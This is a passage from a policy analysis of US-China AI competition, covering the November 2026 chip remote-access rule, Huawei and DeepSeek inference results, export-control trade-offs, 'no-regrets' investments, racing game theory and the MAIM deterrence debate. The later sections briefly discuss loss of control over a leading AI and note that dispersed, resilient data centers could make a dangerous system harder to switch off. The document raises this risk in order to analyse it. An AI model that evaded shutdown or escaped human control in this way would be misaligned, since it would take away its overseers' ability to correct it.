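On November 16, BIS released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. It made four main changes:

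- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to supply a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies' sites there are exempt if the exporter files reports.
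- Factories that make or package chips for designers in certain countries have fewer ways to show that a design isn't a restricted AI chip.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally repealed.

The first change matters most for China. A Chinese company already needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centers anywhere in the world, but a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to the Chinese company. The new restrictions apply to data centers in any country, depending on who the customers are, although Johnson describes them as applying to data centers in embargoed countries.

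The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million across linked data centers, or about 760 H200s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips would need about six months to train a model comparable to Alibaba's from mid-2025. The threshold therefore allows ordinary business use and small experiments, but not training a frontier model in a reasonable time.

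BIS will decide case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban. Data centers that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. That could become a loophole, because the same chips can also train language models.

None of the four changes withdrew the January policy on H200 sales. Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping the chips, but according to Reuters, interim chief executive Colette Kress didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia was under heavy political pressure, and the administration was divided. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and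 the National Security Council wrote the rule. Another change of direction wouldn't be surprising.

### What Huawei's chips can do

If the controls hold, Chinese labs will depend on Huawei, which makes only a small fraction as much compute as Nvidia. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) attributes part of Huawei's difficulty to quality, since only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks for its Ascend 950 meet the intended standard. Huawei sorts both into grades and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory, so it can sell parts it might otherwise discard. Nvidia sorts only its processors. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory probably contribute to these problems by leaving Chinese factories with less suitable equipment.

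Shan and Patel are more impressed by Huawei's software. They call the ecosystem mature and think DeepSeek will probably be using it for most of its work by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek can't buy enough Nvidia chips, and Huawei has no frontier lab of its own to show customers what its chips can do.

On December 1, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950s. The company said the chips were already handling substantial traffic from real users, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, and the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds.

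Those figures are less remarkable than they look, because most of the input came from a cache, a store of results from earlier requests. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) ("DeepSeek open-sources its Ascend inference code"), gives the share as 97.2%, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens for an average request. DeepSeek reports that each chip processes 929,600 input tokens a second counting cached tokens and 26,030 without them, so caching makes the speed look about 36 times as high.

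Caching is normal practice, and the results are good evidence that Huawei's chips can serve customers well. They are much weaker evidence that the chips can train a frontier model, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without too many failures. But even chips that can only run models help a lab train them. They free the lab's Nvidia chips for training, and they can handle much of reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running a model.

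### Did the controls make Chinese AI more open?

The controls may also have pushed Chinese developers toward open-weight models, which a foreign supplier can't cut off once they are downloaded. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this by counting how often programmers copied projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks around four US policy changes. Three were chip controls, from October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The fourth was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking.

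Copying of language-model projects rose by 0.143 copies per project per week in the group associated with China and by 0.012 in the American group. But the study inferred location from the time of day, counting everything up to hour 17 as Chinese and everything later as American. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group covers three-quarters of the day, including the whole European working day and the New York morning.

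The dates studied also make the effect of the controls harder to isolate. The baseline week before the October 2022 controls fell during a Chinese national holiday, so Chinese activity would probably have risen the next week anyway. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls. Jin and colleagues also compare language-model projects with other software, which should remove most of the holiday effect but not the effect of a popular new model.

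The study found that Chinese research on smaller and more efficient models grew faster than American research after 2022. It compared numbers of papers, though, so the difference may partly reflect the rapid growth of Chinese AI research overall. Open models and efficiency research grew in China while the controls tightened, but the study can't show that the controls were the cause, and Jin and colleagues describe the link as an association. If the controls did help Chinese open models spread, the effect has reached the United States, because American researchers now mention these models about as often as Chinese researchers do.

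### Why both sides can claim success

No one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if China had been free to buy chips after 2022. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts thought in 2022 that the United States was at least three years ahead. By July 2026, the gap on some tests was a matter of weeks. Critics conclude that the controls failed, while supporters reply that China might have caught up completely without them. The shrinking gap can't settle the dispute because both sides can explain it.

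Critics and supporters of the controls also disagree about their effect on Huawei. Critics argue that the controls gave the company customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Supporters reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and that controls on chipmaking equipment have kept Huawei's output small.

An official can still make a rough estimate. Suppose Chinese companies would have two or three times as much compute without the controls. They probably still couldn't afford to match the United States, since even Alibaba plans to spend far less than the big American companies. By the formula above, a shortage of that size sets China back 7 to 11 months. But the formula overstates China's actual lag by a factor of roughly two to seven, and dividing by the same factor gives a delay of one to five months.

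The controls have probably delayed Chinese models by between one and 11 months. The lower part of that range applies if Chinese labs found their efficient methods mainly because they were short of chips, while the higher part is more accurate if they would have found the same methods anyway.

The November rule may allow a better estimate, because some Chinese labs rent much more compute abroad than others. If the labs that rent the most fall behind the rest during 2027, and the rented chips have actually gone offline, that will be fairly good evidence that a shortage of compute was holding Chinese labs back.

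### When a delay is worth having

The case for strict controls is strongest if progress is fast and advances are hard to copy, because even a lead of a few months could then compound.

If AI progress is fast and copying is easy, the controls do less to keep Chinese labs from building strong models, but they still limit how many instances of those models China can run. A country with seven times the chips can run roughly seven times as many AI systems of the same quality as researchers, hackers or defenders. Total compute therefore matters more here than whether China has the best chips, so large sales of older chips would undermine the controls.

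Slow AI progress would give Huawei time to grow. Suppose China has a seventh as much compute as the United States under the controls, but would have half as much if it could buy chips freely. If Huawei's growth raised that fraction by 30% a year, China would pass one-half after about five years, and from then on it would have more compute than it would have had without the controls. At 10% a year, this would take about 13 years. These growth rates are invented. If Huawei keeps falling further behind Nvidia, as Anthropic expects it to in 2027, the controls may never backfire in this way.

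Export controls are least useful if progress is slow and copying is easy, because the two countries would be competing mainly for customers. If progress is slow but copying is hard, controls are somewhat more useful, but in a contest that lasts decades, restricting chipmaking machines matters more than restricting this year's chips.

A shortage of chips might also lead more Chinese researchers to look for a technical path that needs little compute, and so make the controls less effective.

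### The arguments for selling and for refusing

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for selling chips to China. In April he called it "a disservice to our country" for American technology companies to concede the Chinese market. The argument is that Chinese programmers who build on Nvidia's chips will keep needing them, while Huawei loses the revenue and practice it needs to improve. DeepSeek's newly published code also runs on Nvidia's latest chips, so that reliance hasn't disappeared.

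The best reply to Huang's argument that chip sales would keep China dependent is that Beijing limited H200 imports even after Washington allowed them. Generous export rules can't make China dependent if its government refuses to become so. Huang's supporters could answer that Beijing is this cautious only because it learned from earlier controls that supplies might stop. They may be right, but a new offer of chips won't convince Beijing that the supply is secure.

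Programmable Mutter argues more broadly that the losses from reduced trade looked trivial only because of the prospect of self-improving AI, and that without that prospect the controls lose much of their justification. This objection was stronger in 2025, when the essay came out, than it is after the progress of 2026. The supply of chips also limits how much AI a country can use, which matters even if superintelligence is far off.

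Retaliation is a more practical worry. Rhodium Group's *All In* identified three bets behind the October 2023 controls: that allies would cooperate, that time favoured the United States, and that diplomacy could contain the conflict. China's hold on rare earths, metals that many industries need, has made the third bet look doubtful. As part of a truce in November 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new restrictions on rare earths.

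But China sometimes keeps talking after a new control. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the United States announced the November rule. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to keep their trade truce but made no breakthrough on chips or rare earths.

### Choosing a form of control

The four main choices differ most in how easily the government could correct a mistake.

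| Choice | Main costs | How soon it affects China | How easily the US can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten controls on chips and equipment | Lost sales, friction with allies, possible retaliation | A year or more, since China keeps the chips it has | Easy in law, but customers may have moved to Huawei |
| Hold the present rules | Few new costs, but smugglers and companies keep finding gaps | Little immediate change | Easy |
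| Sell older chips | China gets more compute | Months, if Beijing agrees | It can stop new sales but can't recall chips |
| Control use instead of sale | Checks on customers, and lost business for foreign data centers | About three months for existing arrangements | Fairly easy, since a data center can cut off or restore access |

Selling older chips brings in money, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that H200 sales also help China develop better frontier models and make enforcement harder. By the formula above, sales that raised China's total compute by 10% would save China a month at most, while sales that doubled its compute could save seven months. A small, fixed quota would therefore do limited harm, but it would also do little to keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia.

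Controlling use means letting Chinese companies rent chips that stay in a data center outside China, under licence and up to a limit. American companies would still earn money from the chips, and the United States could have the data center's operator cut off access in a crisis. But operators often can't tell who is behind a customer or what the customer's calculations are for, so a Chinese lab could get around the limit by renting through several shell companies that each stay below it.

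The legal basis is also incomplete. For nearly twenty years, BIS has held that cloud computing is not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The November rule instead restricts the export of the chips, so it doesn't seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. The bill, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access directly, but it still needs Senate approval and the president's signature.

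How strict export controls should be depends partly on the odds of superintelligence by 2029. Someone who puts those odds near 65% has good reason to stop H200 sales and keep the rental limit low, despite the lost business. If the odds are only 10%, Huawei's growth over the next decade matters more, and it makes sense to license more rentals so that Chinese labs have less reason to switch to Huawei's chips.

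Both officials should want strict controls on chipmaking machines, because those machines determine how fast China can replace whatever the United States withholds. They should also prefer renting chips to selling them. If either official turns out to be wrong about the next few years, the government can change a rental limit within months, but an H200 in a Chinese data center will keep working for years.

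## Investing in what is useful in most futures

Some policies, unlike strict chip controls, might be worth having whatever the odds of superintelligence. Supporters often call them "no-regrets" measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol, where about 80 people from government, companies and research groups discussed steps that would better prepare the country without relying on confident predictions about AI.

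Hardly any measure is the best choice in every future, so a fairer test is whether its benefits exceed its costs in most futures and it does little lasting harm in the rest. The answer also depends on how much is done. One new power line into a crowded region would be worth building in almost any future, but the fiftieth new power plant might not be.

### Adoption at home, and what decided earlier contests

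Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that using new technologies widely has done more for countries' economic power than inventing them. His argument is about *general-purpose technologies*, which keep improving and have many different uses. Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of Power* (2021), contrast these with the screw, which people use everywhere but only to fasten things.

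Steam engines, electricity and computers each raised growth only after many ordinary firms had changed how they worked. That took decades and required a large supply of competent people as well as a few brilliant ones. An article from the publisher O'Reilly summarises Ding's view that the United States stayed ahead of Japan because Americans spread the computer through more of their economy.

Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told the Senate that China had a "diffusion deficit". In a 2020 index, China's average world rank on innovation measures was 13.8, close to 11.9 for the United States, but its average rank on measures of how well new technology spreads was 47.2, against 26.9 for the United States. Observers who judged the Soviet Union by its research had overestimated it in the same way. Ding said that the argument has less bearing on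 military power. Parts of the testimony are out of date, including the claim that Chinese language models were years behind.

AI could break the historical pattern because, unlike the electric motor, it can do research. If its progress compounds, the inventing country's lead could grow while other countries are still adopting an older version. AI might also supply the skilled labour that Ding thinks is decisive. One speaker at the Capitol meeting described AGI as millions of programmers limited only by compute, a limit that would favour the United States.

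Even a hospital with brilliant AI has to change its procedures, replace old record systems and satisfy regulators. Ding's pattern is probably a good guide if progress levels off, though it is doubtful that it would hold if superintelligence arrives. Investing in adoption is worthwhile in both cases, because usable records, faster government purchasing and staff who know when to check an answer would also help a country use much stronger AI. These investments matter even more if Chinese models catch up.

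Ding recommends community college courses and advisers who help small businesses adopt AI. If AI advances quickly, lessons on particular tools would soon be out of date, but the loss can be small. Pushing unreliable systems into important work just to raise the adoption figures would be a worse mistake.

### Who uses AI more

More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official report cited in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Microsoft's estimate was much lower. In February, THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reported that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States.

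Microsoft's figure for China is almost certainly too low. It relies partly on data from Windows computers, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China. A share of 15.4% would be about 150 million people, yet the chatbot Doubao alone has more than 100 million users a day. The official count, however, may include many people who use AI only occasionally.

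Microsoft's data are better for the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, 33.0% of working-age Americans used AI, which ranked the country 21st in the world (IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* ["Microsoft report: global working-age AI adoption reaches 18.8% in Q2 2026, up 1%"], 2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 70.1%.

Ding's theory is mainly about businesses, and most American businesses don't yet use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of the year. Those firms employed 32% of workers, and 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer parts of the business. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found little change by May, with use between 17% and 20%. AI use seems to be more common among workers than among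 firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025.

China was already good at consumer technology such as mobile payments when Ding described its diffusion deficit, so having 700 million AI users doesn't refute the idea. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports that 76% of users ask AI questions and 38% use it to process text, which reveals little about AI use in factories or offices. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa discusses why China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many people assume.

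### Exports of American systems

Exports are most useful when the United States and China are competing for customers, which is most likely if progress stalls and China catches up. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing is already preparing for this competition with cheap, open-weight models. These models are also winning customers in the United States. Chan notes that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

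If progress is fast, exports could do harm. More foreign accounts give Chinese labs more ways to distil American models, and nobody can recall published weights. In a dispute, a host government could shut down American data centers in its country. Exports also use chips that American labs may need at home.

Access sold over the internet is the easiest to withdraw, since the company can close an account. Open-weight models are riskier, but the risk depends on how capable they are. Because the best Chinese open-weight models are ahead of the best American ones, an American company could release one considerably better than any American open-weight model so far without giving Chinese labs a stronger model than they already have. Chan suggests financial incentives for such releases. The government would need to test each model before its release, because one with an average score similar to the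 Chinese models' might be much better at hacking.

### Electricity

Chan cites a forecast that American data centers will use 426 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, or about 49 gigawatts on average. In 2025 alone, China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity, most of it solar and wind. Even if those plants average only a fifth of their maximum output, they supply more than twice what American data centers are expected to use in 2030.

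Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, use a steeper forecast from Anthropic that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of *new* power for AI by 2028. Both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan now advises Anthropic. The forecasts measure slightly different things, but the gap between them shows how easily someone could build too much.

If AI progress is fast, a shortage of power would leave expensive chips idle. If China catches up, its surplus of electricity will help it run Huawei's less efficient chips. Building new power plants is most dangerous if progress stalls. At an assumed $2,000 a kilowatt, 50 gigawatts would cost $100 billion, about 15% of what the four largest American spenders planned for 2026, so they could afford it. But if utilities paid for the plants and the data centers never opened, households could be covering the cost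 for decades.

The government can avoid most of this risk by starting with faster permits, transmission lines and transformers, which would also serve factories and electric cars and so pay off even if AI disappoints. Construction of power plants meant only for AI should wait until a company has signed a long contract to pay for the electricity, whether or not the company uses it.

### Skilled people

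Buchanan and Collins cite research showing that 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States between 2010 and 2021 were born abroad, as were 70% of graduate students in AI. A talented researcher who stays in the United States helps American work and may also be someone a Chinese lab would otherwise have hired.

Researchers with new ideas are useful in all three futures. If progress stalls, the United States will need them more than anything else. If China catches up, the two countries will compete for them even harder. If progress is fast, human researchers might eventually become less important, but they would matter a great deal until then.

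Visas cost the government very little, but current policy discourages applicants. In September 2025, the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B skilled-worker visas. A frontier lab can easily pay that, but a university group or a start-up with an unusual idea often can't, so the fee probably adds to the concentration on language models.

The main danger of skilled immigration is espionage, which calls for checks on people who will have access to sensitive work. Training Americans is risky because AI may take over some of the tasks they learn. That risk is lower for electricians and technicians than for people trained only to write routine code.

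### Manufacturing and robotics

American companies lead in self-driving cars and in AI models for robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to produce robots on China's scale. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a RAND study of 1,181 AI developers. The study found that Chinese companies were more concentrated in robotics, manufacturing and energy, and American companies in software, health care and research. It compared what companies work on, not how good their products are.

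Factories keep their value if AI stalls, and they matter more if Chinese models become as good as American ones. They also matter if progress is fast, because someone still has to build what AI designs.

Factories are expensive and slow to build, and governments often subsidise the wrong ones. A humanoid robot designed in 2026 could be obsolete in three years if AI improves quickly. It is safer to subsidise motors, batteries, sensors and machine tools, which many industries can use, than to spend heavily on a single product such as finished humanoids.

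### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the results of a training run without paying for it. If progress is fast and copying is otherwise hard, the United States could lose its entire lead this way. Buchanan and Collins want the government to warn labs about foreign hacking attempts, help them vet staff and advise them on security. They think the labs' methods for using compute efficiently are also a target, and probably less well guarded than the military secrets of the Cold War.

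If AI progress stalls, a company whose model weights are stolen still loses sales, but the United States loses less. If China catches up through its own research or distillation, guarding the weights does little to slow China down, but it could still keep dangerous models away from criminals.

Ordinary good security is worthwhile in any future. Much stricter measures, such as isolating researchers from outside networks and limiting what they can discuss, would slow their work every day, so they make sense only if the model they protect is powerful enough. A blanket ban on foreign staff would be worse, because it would lose the benefits of skilled immigration.

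### Fewer and smaller accidents

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country can gain an advantage over its rivals by having fewer and less damaging AI accidents. Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, two small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw, for example by starting a fire and silencing the alarm. If the parts are also *tightly coupled*, meaning events move fast and operators can't isolate the failure, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow concluded that some accidents in such systems are inevitable, however good the safety devices are.

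Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to power grids, supply chains and computer networks, which are often complex and tightly coupled. Jackson therefore thinks countries should try to maximise the net benefit of AI, after subtracting the costs of accidents, misuse and social disruption. Jackson's paper considers four futures, ranging from a large net benefit to a large net cost. In the middle two, a country that gets advanced AI later but has 5% lower accident costs eventually overtakes the country that got it first.

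How long this takes depends on how costly accidents are. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the leader starts *h* years earlier. If accidents cost the leader 90 a year, it gains 10, while the follower's costs are 85.5 and it gains 14.5. The follower overtakes after *t* years, where

10 × t = 14.5 × (t − h),

so t is about 3.2 times h, or a little over three years for a one-year head start. But if accidents cost the leader only 10 a year, the gains are 90 and 90.5, and overtaking takes 181 years.

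Jackson says that incidents so far have done relatively little damage, which suggests the second case is closer to the present. The calculation also assumes steady benefits, but a leader whose advantage compounds might never be overtaken. The claim that resilience wins races is therefore weak for now, though it would be much stronger if accidents became more serious. The ordinary reason for resilience, that accidents do damage, holds even without a race.

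Many of Jackson's measures are cheap. Companies can limit how fast an AI agent acts, so that a mistake produces ten unwanted orders instead of thousands. They can also restrict its access and keep a way to stop it. Infrastructure operators can preserve manual controls, and data centers can learn to shut off one customer's AI without cutting off everyone else. Better defences against hacking and disease would be useful even if AI never made either threat worse. If China catches up and publishes its models, these defences become more important, because the United States can't control who uses those models.

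The meeting in the Capitol produced six options that would support this work:

- definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do, with warning signs to watch for
- government capacity to test models, and safety standards for high-risk uses
- war games and plans for AI emergencies
- secure channels through which companies can report incidents
- a central office to coordinate the response, partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center
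- closer coordination with allies

Exercises and a few hundred expert testers would cost little and help in any future. Standards are harder to judge, since strict ones could delay useful products. A new central office could be valuable in a crisis, but if progress stalled it might remain for years with little to do. The government could start with a small team and enlarge it if serious incidents become more common.

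### Ranking the measures

The ratings in this ranking are judgments. A measure ranks higher the more futures there are in which its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and lower if it could do serious harm.

| Rank | Measure | Fast progress | Stall | China catches up | Main way it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resilience | High | Medium | High | Heavy rules delay useful AI |
| 2 | Skilled immigration and training | High at first | High | High | Espionage, or training for work that AI takes over |
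| 3 | Adoption at home | Medium | High | High | Organisations rely on AI that isn't ready |
| 4 | Electricity | High | Medium | High | Households pay for plants that nobody needs |
| 5 | Manufacturing and robotics | Medium | High | High | Subsidies go to products that soon become obsolete |
| 6 | Protecting model weights | Very high | Medium | Low | Secrecy slows research and protects little |
| 7 | Exports | Low or harmful | High | Medium | Rivals copy American systems sooner |

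Resilience ranks first because much of it is cheap and useful against ordinary hacking, blackouts and epidemics. Skilled people rank above adoption because they can move to other work if AI disappoints. Electricity would rank higher if it meant only permits and power lines. Manufacturing ranks below electricity mainly because it is slower and more likely to attract wasteful subsidies. Exports rank last because they could strengthen China in the future where that would matter most.

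A measure that ranks low can still be important. Suppose strict protection of model weights cost $5 billion a year for four years, and there were only a 10% chance of AI so powerful that a theft would be disastrous. The protection would still be worthwhile if it prevented a loss of more than $200 billion in that future. The four largest American spenders planned more than three times that amount for 2026.

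## Reducing the danger of the race itself

Most of these measures assume that it is good for the United States to be ahead. But a lead wouldn't help much if a frightened rival started a war over it, if a rushed system caused an accident on the scale of a pandemic, or if people lost control of the leading AI. Racing can make all three more likely, and a country may race even when it knows this.

### Why both countries might race when neither wants to

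*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models the contest as a game between two countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a careful pace and a faster one that takes resources away from managing risk. One country is certain to develop AGI first and gets a payoff A, while the other gets B for adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the careful country's chance drops to x. If either speeds up, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

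Speeding up is each country's best choice, whatever the other does, when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. When it is greater than c, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both countries speed up even though both would be better off if neither did.

Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating a fast one. **These values are invented.** The left side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. A country's expected payoff depends on the shared cost:

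| Shared cost | Its own choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Careful | 60 | 34 |
| 10 | Speed up | 66 | 50 |
| 20 | Careful | 60 | 24 |
| 20 | Speed up | 56 | 40 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by speeding up whatever its rival does, so both speed up and get 50 each, although they could have had 60. When the cost is 20, each country does better by matching its rival, so the outcome depends on trust. A country should stay careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to do the same (16 ÷ 20). If the cost were 40, that threshold would fall to 40%.

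The shared cost is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500 for each country, five times what first place is worth, then a shared cost of 16 corresponds to an added 3.2% chance of catastrophe. Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell 2% from 5%, but an official who thinks racing adds 2% will conclude that the country has to race, while one who thinks it adds 5% will conclude that a deal is possible.

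Verification can help even when the cost is only 10. Suppose both countries promise to be careful, and inspectors have some chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to speed up as well. A country that cheats receives 66 if it isn't caught and 50 if it is. Keeping the promise is worth 60, so cheating is the worse choice if the chance of being caught is above 37.5%. Inspections can miss some cheating, but they have to be quick, because a country that gains a head start before it is caught will receive more than 50.

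The model is more pessimistic than it needs to be because it assumes that the shared cost is the same whether one country races or both do, so a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the things they might change. If one racer imposed a cost of 20 and two imposed 40, a country with a racing rival would get 24 by staying careful and only 20 by racing too, and care would be the better choice in every case. Two hurried projects are probably more dangerous than one, though perhaps not twice as dangerous.

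The report also has a version with many rounds. In each round AGI arrives with some probability, and until then both countries earn ordinary returns from their AI. If each country keeps to the pace it chose, mutual care is stable as long as

((1 − p) ÷ p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where p is the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns per round when both are careful, and F is what it earns by speeding up alone. In the example with a cost of 10, the square bracket is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, careful development has to earn only about 0.7 more per round than racing. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 6 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early.

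Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. It also begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma, but here the two countries end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Root then adds AGI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a first strike, each of which makes the competition worse. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repetition can help, because a country that cheats today can expect its rival to race from then on. The two papers do agree about shared danger. When Root adds risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse and misaligned AI, cooperation to stop the technology spreading becomes possible.

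Neither model can predict what Washington and Beijing will do. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are equally strong and see the same risks and rewards, but the United States has seven times China's compute and Beijing may care less about AGI. The models are more useful for sorting policies by how they reduce the danger. A policy can make coming second less frightening, make the shared risk clearer to both governments, or let each see what the other is doing.

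### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to discourage racing, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country rushes to build superintelligence, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds, and the expectation of this response is meant to deter every country from trying.

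Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. The rival can't rely on promises of good behaviour, so it has a strong motive to act first. It also has the means, because frontier data centers are huge, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground, while most labs' security is lax and the chip supply chain is fragile. Governments would therefore be tempted to attack such projects even without a theory of deterrence. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is meant to make this situation safer by adding an agreed ladder of responses, from covert interference with training runs up to physical attack, and talks about which activities would trigger them, chiefly AI research that runs without people.

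MAIM is only partly like nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a country attacks before its rival has done any harm.

Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues think the threat isn't credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A country might also race harder to reach superintelligence before the attack came. In an earlier essay, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Mazarr and the same colleagues argued that a country would lose about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

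Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these are dangers of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives governments a way to manage them. They also argue that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. American generals have hinted that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid.

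This is a fair point about power grids, but blackouts are obvious to everyone. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's AI progress is much harder than MAIM's supporters admit, and events in 2026 have strengthened the objection. At OpenAI, the share of research tasks that agents finish alone has been rising gradually, with no clear point at which research became automated. METR needed three months inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. A foreign spy agency would have to make the same judgment quickly and from outside.

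Even a fairly good agency would raise false alarms. Suppose each country assesses the other every three months and wrongly concludes 5% of the time that its rival has crossed the line. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm on either side is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. That is tolerable if the first response is an angry phone call, but if it is an attack on a data center, the policy is more dangerous than the race it is meant to restrain.

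The threat also depends on China expecting an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, which is one of the claims Delaney identifies within MAIM in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly don't expect such a moment. Delaney and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, both doubt that either country could get a decisive lead when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could open a large gap quickly. Their argument is harder to dismiss now than when they wrote it.

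### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy to make attacks on AI projects less tempting. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and build defences against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. A rival would then gain less from striking first, and Washington would have less reason to panic if the rival pulled ahead.

Mazarr's own proposal is similar but includes more diplomacy. The two governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence-gathering, keep investing enough not to fall far behind, and harden or disperse their AI infrastructure. Mazarr points out that nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to destroy the other's forces in a first strike, and thinks MAIM gets this backward by making first strikes the policy.

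Rideout and MAIM give opposite advice about data centers. Rideout calls for making them resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy protection as preparation for a dash, and would rather keep projects visible and vulnerable. It is hard to imagine an American president deliberately leaving the country's most valuable industry open to Chinese attack, and data centers need ordinary security against thieves anyway. The warning makes more sense for extreme measures, such as a secret underground training site, because Beijing would know very little about what was inside and would have good reason to assume the worst.

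Neither RAND strategy fully addresses loss of control. If the dangerous system is American, spare data centers, backup power and dispersed copies could make it harder to switch off. A government that follows Rideout should therefore make sure that its officials and the companies can shut these systems down even when an enemy can't. Mazarr's version also depends on superintelligence arriving in many small, uneven steps. If it arrived suddenly, a plan to strengthen the whole of society would have too little time to work.

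### Two kinds of uncertainty

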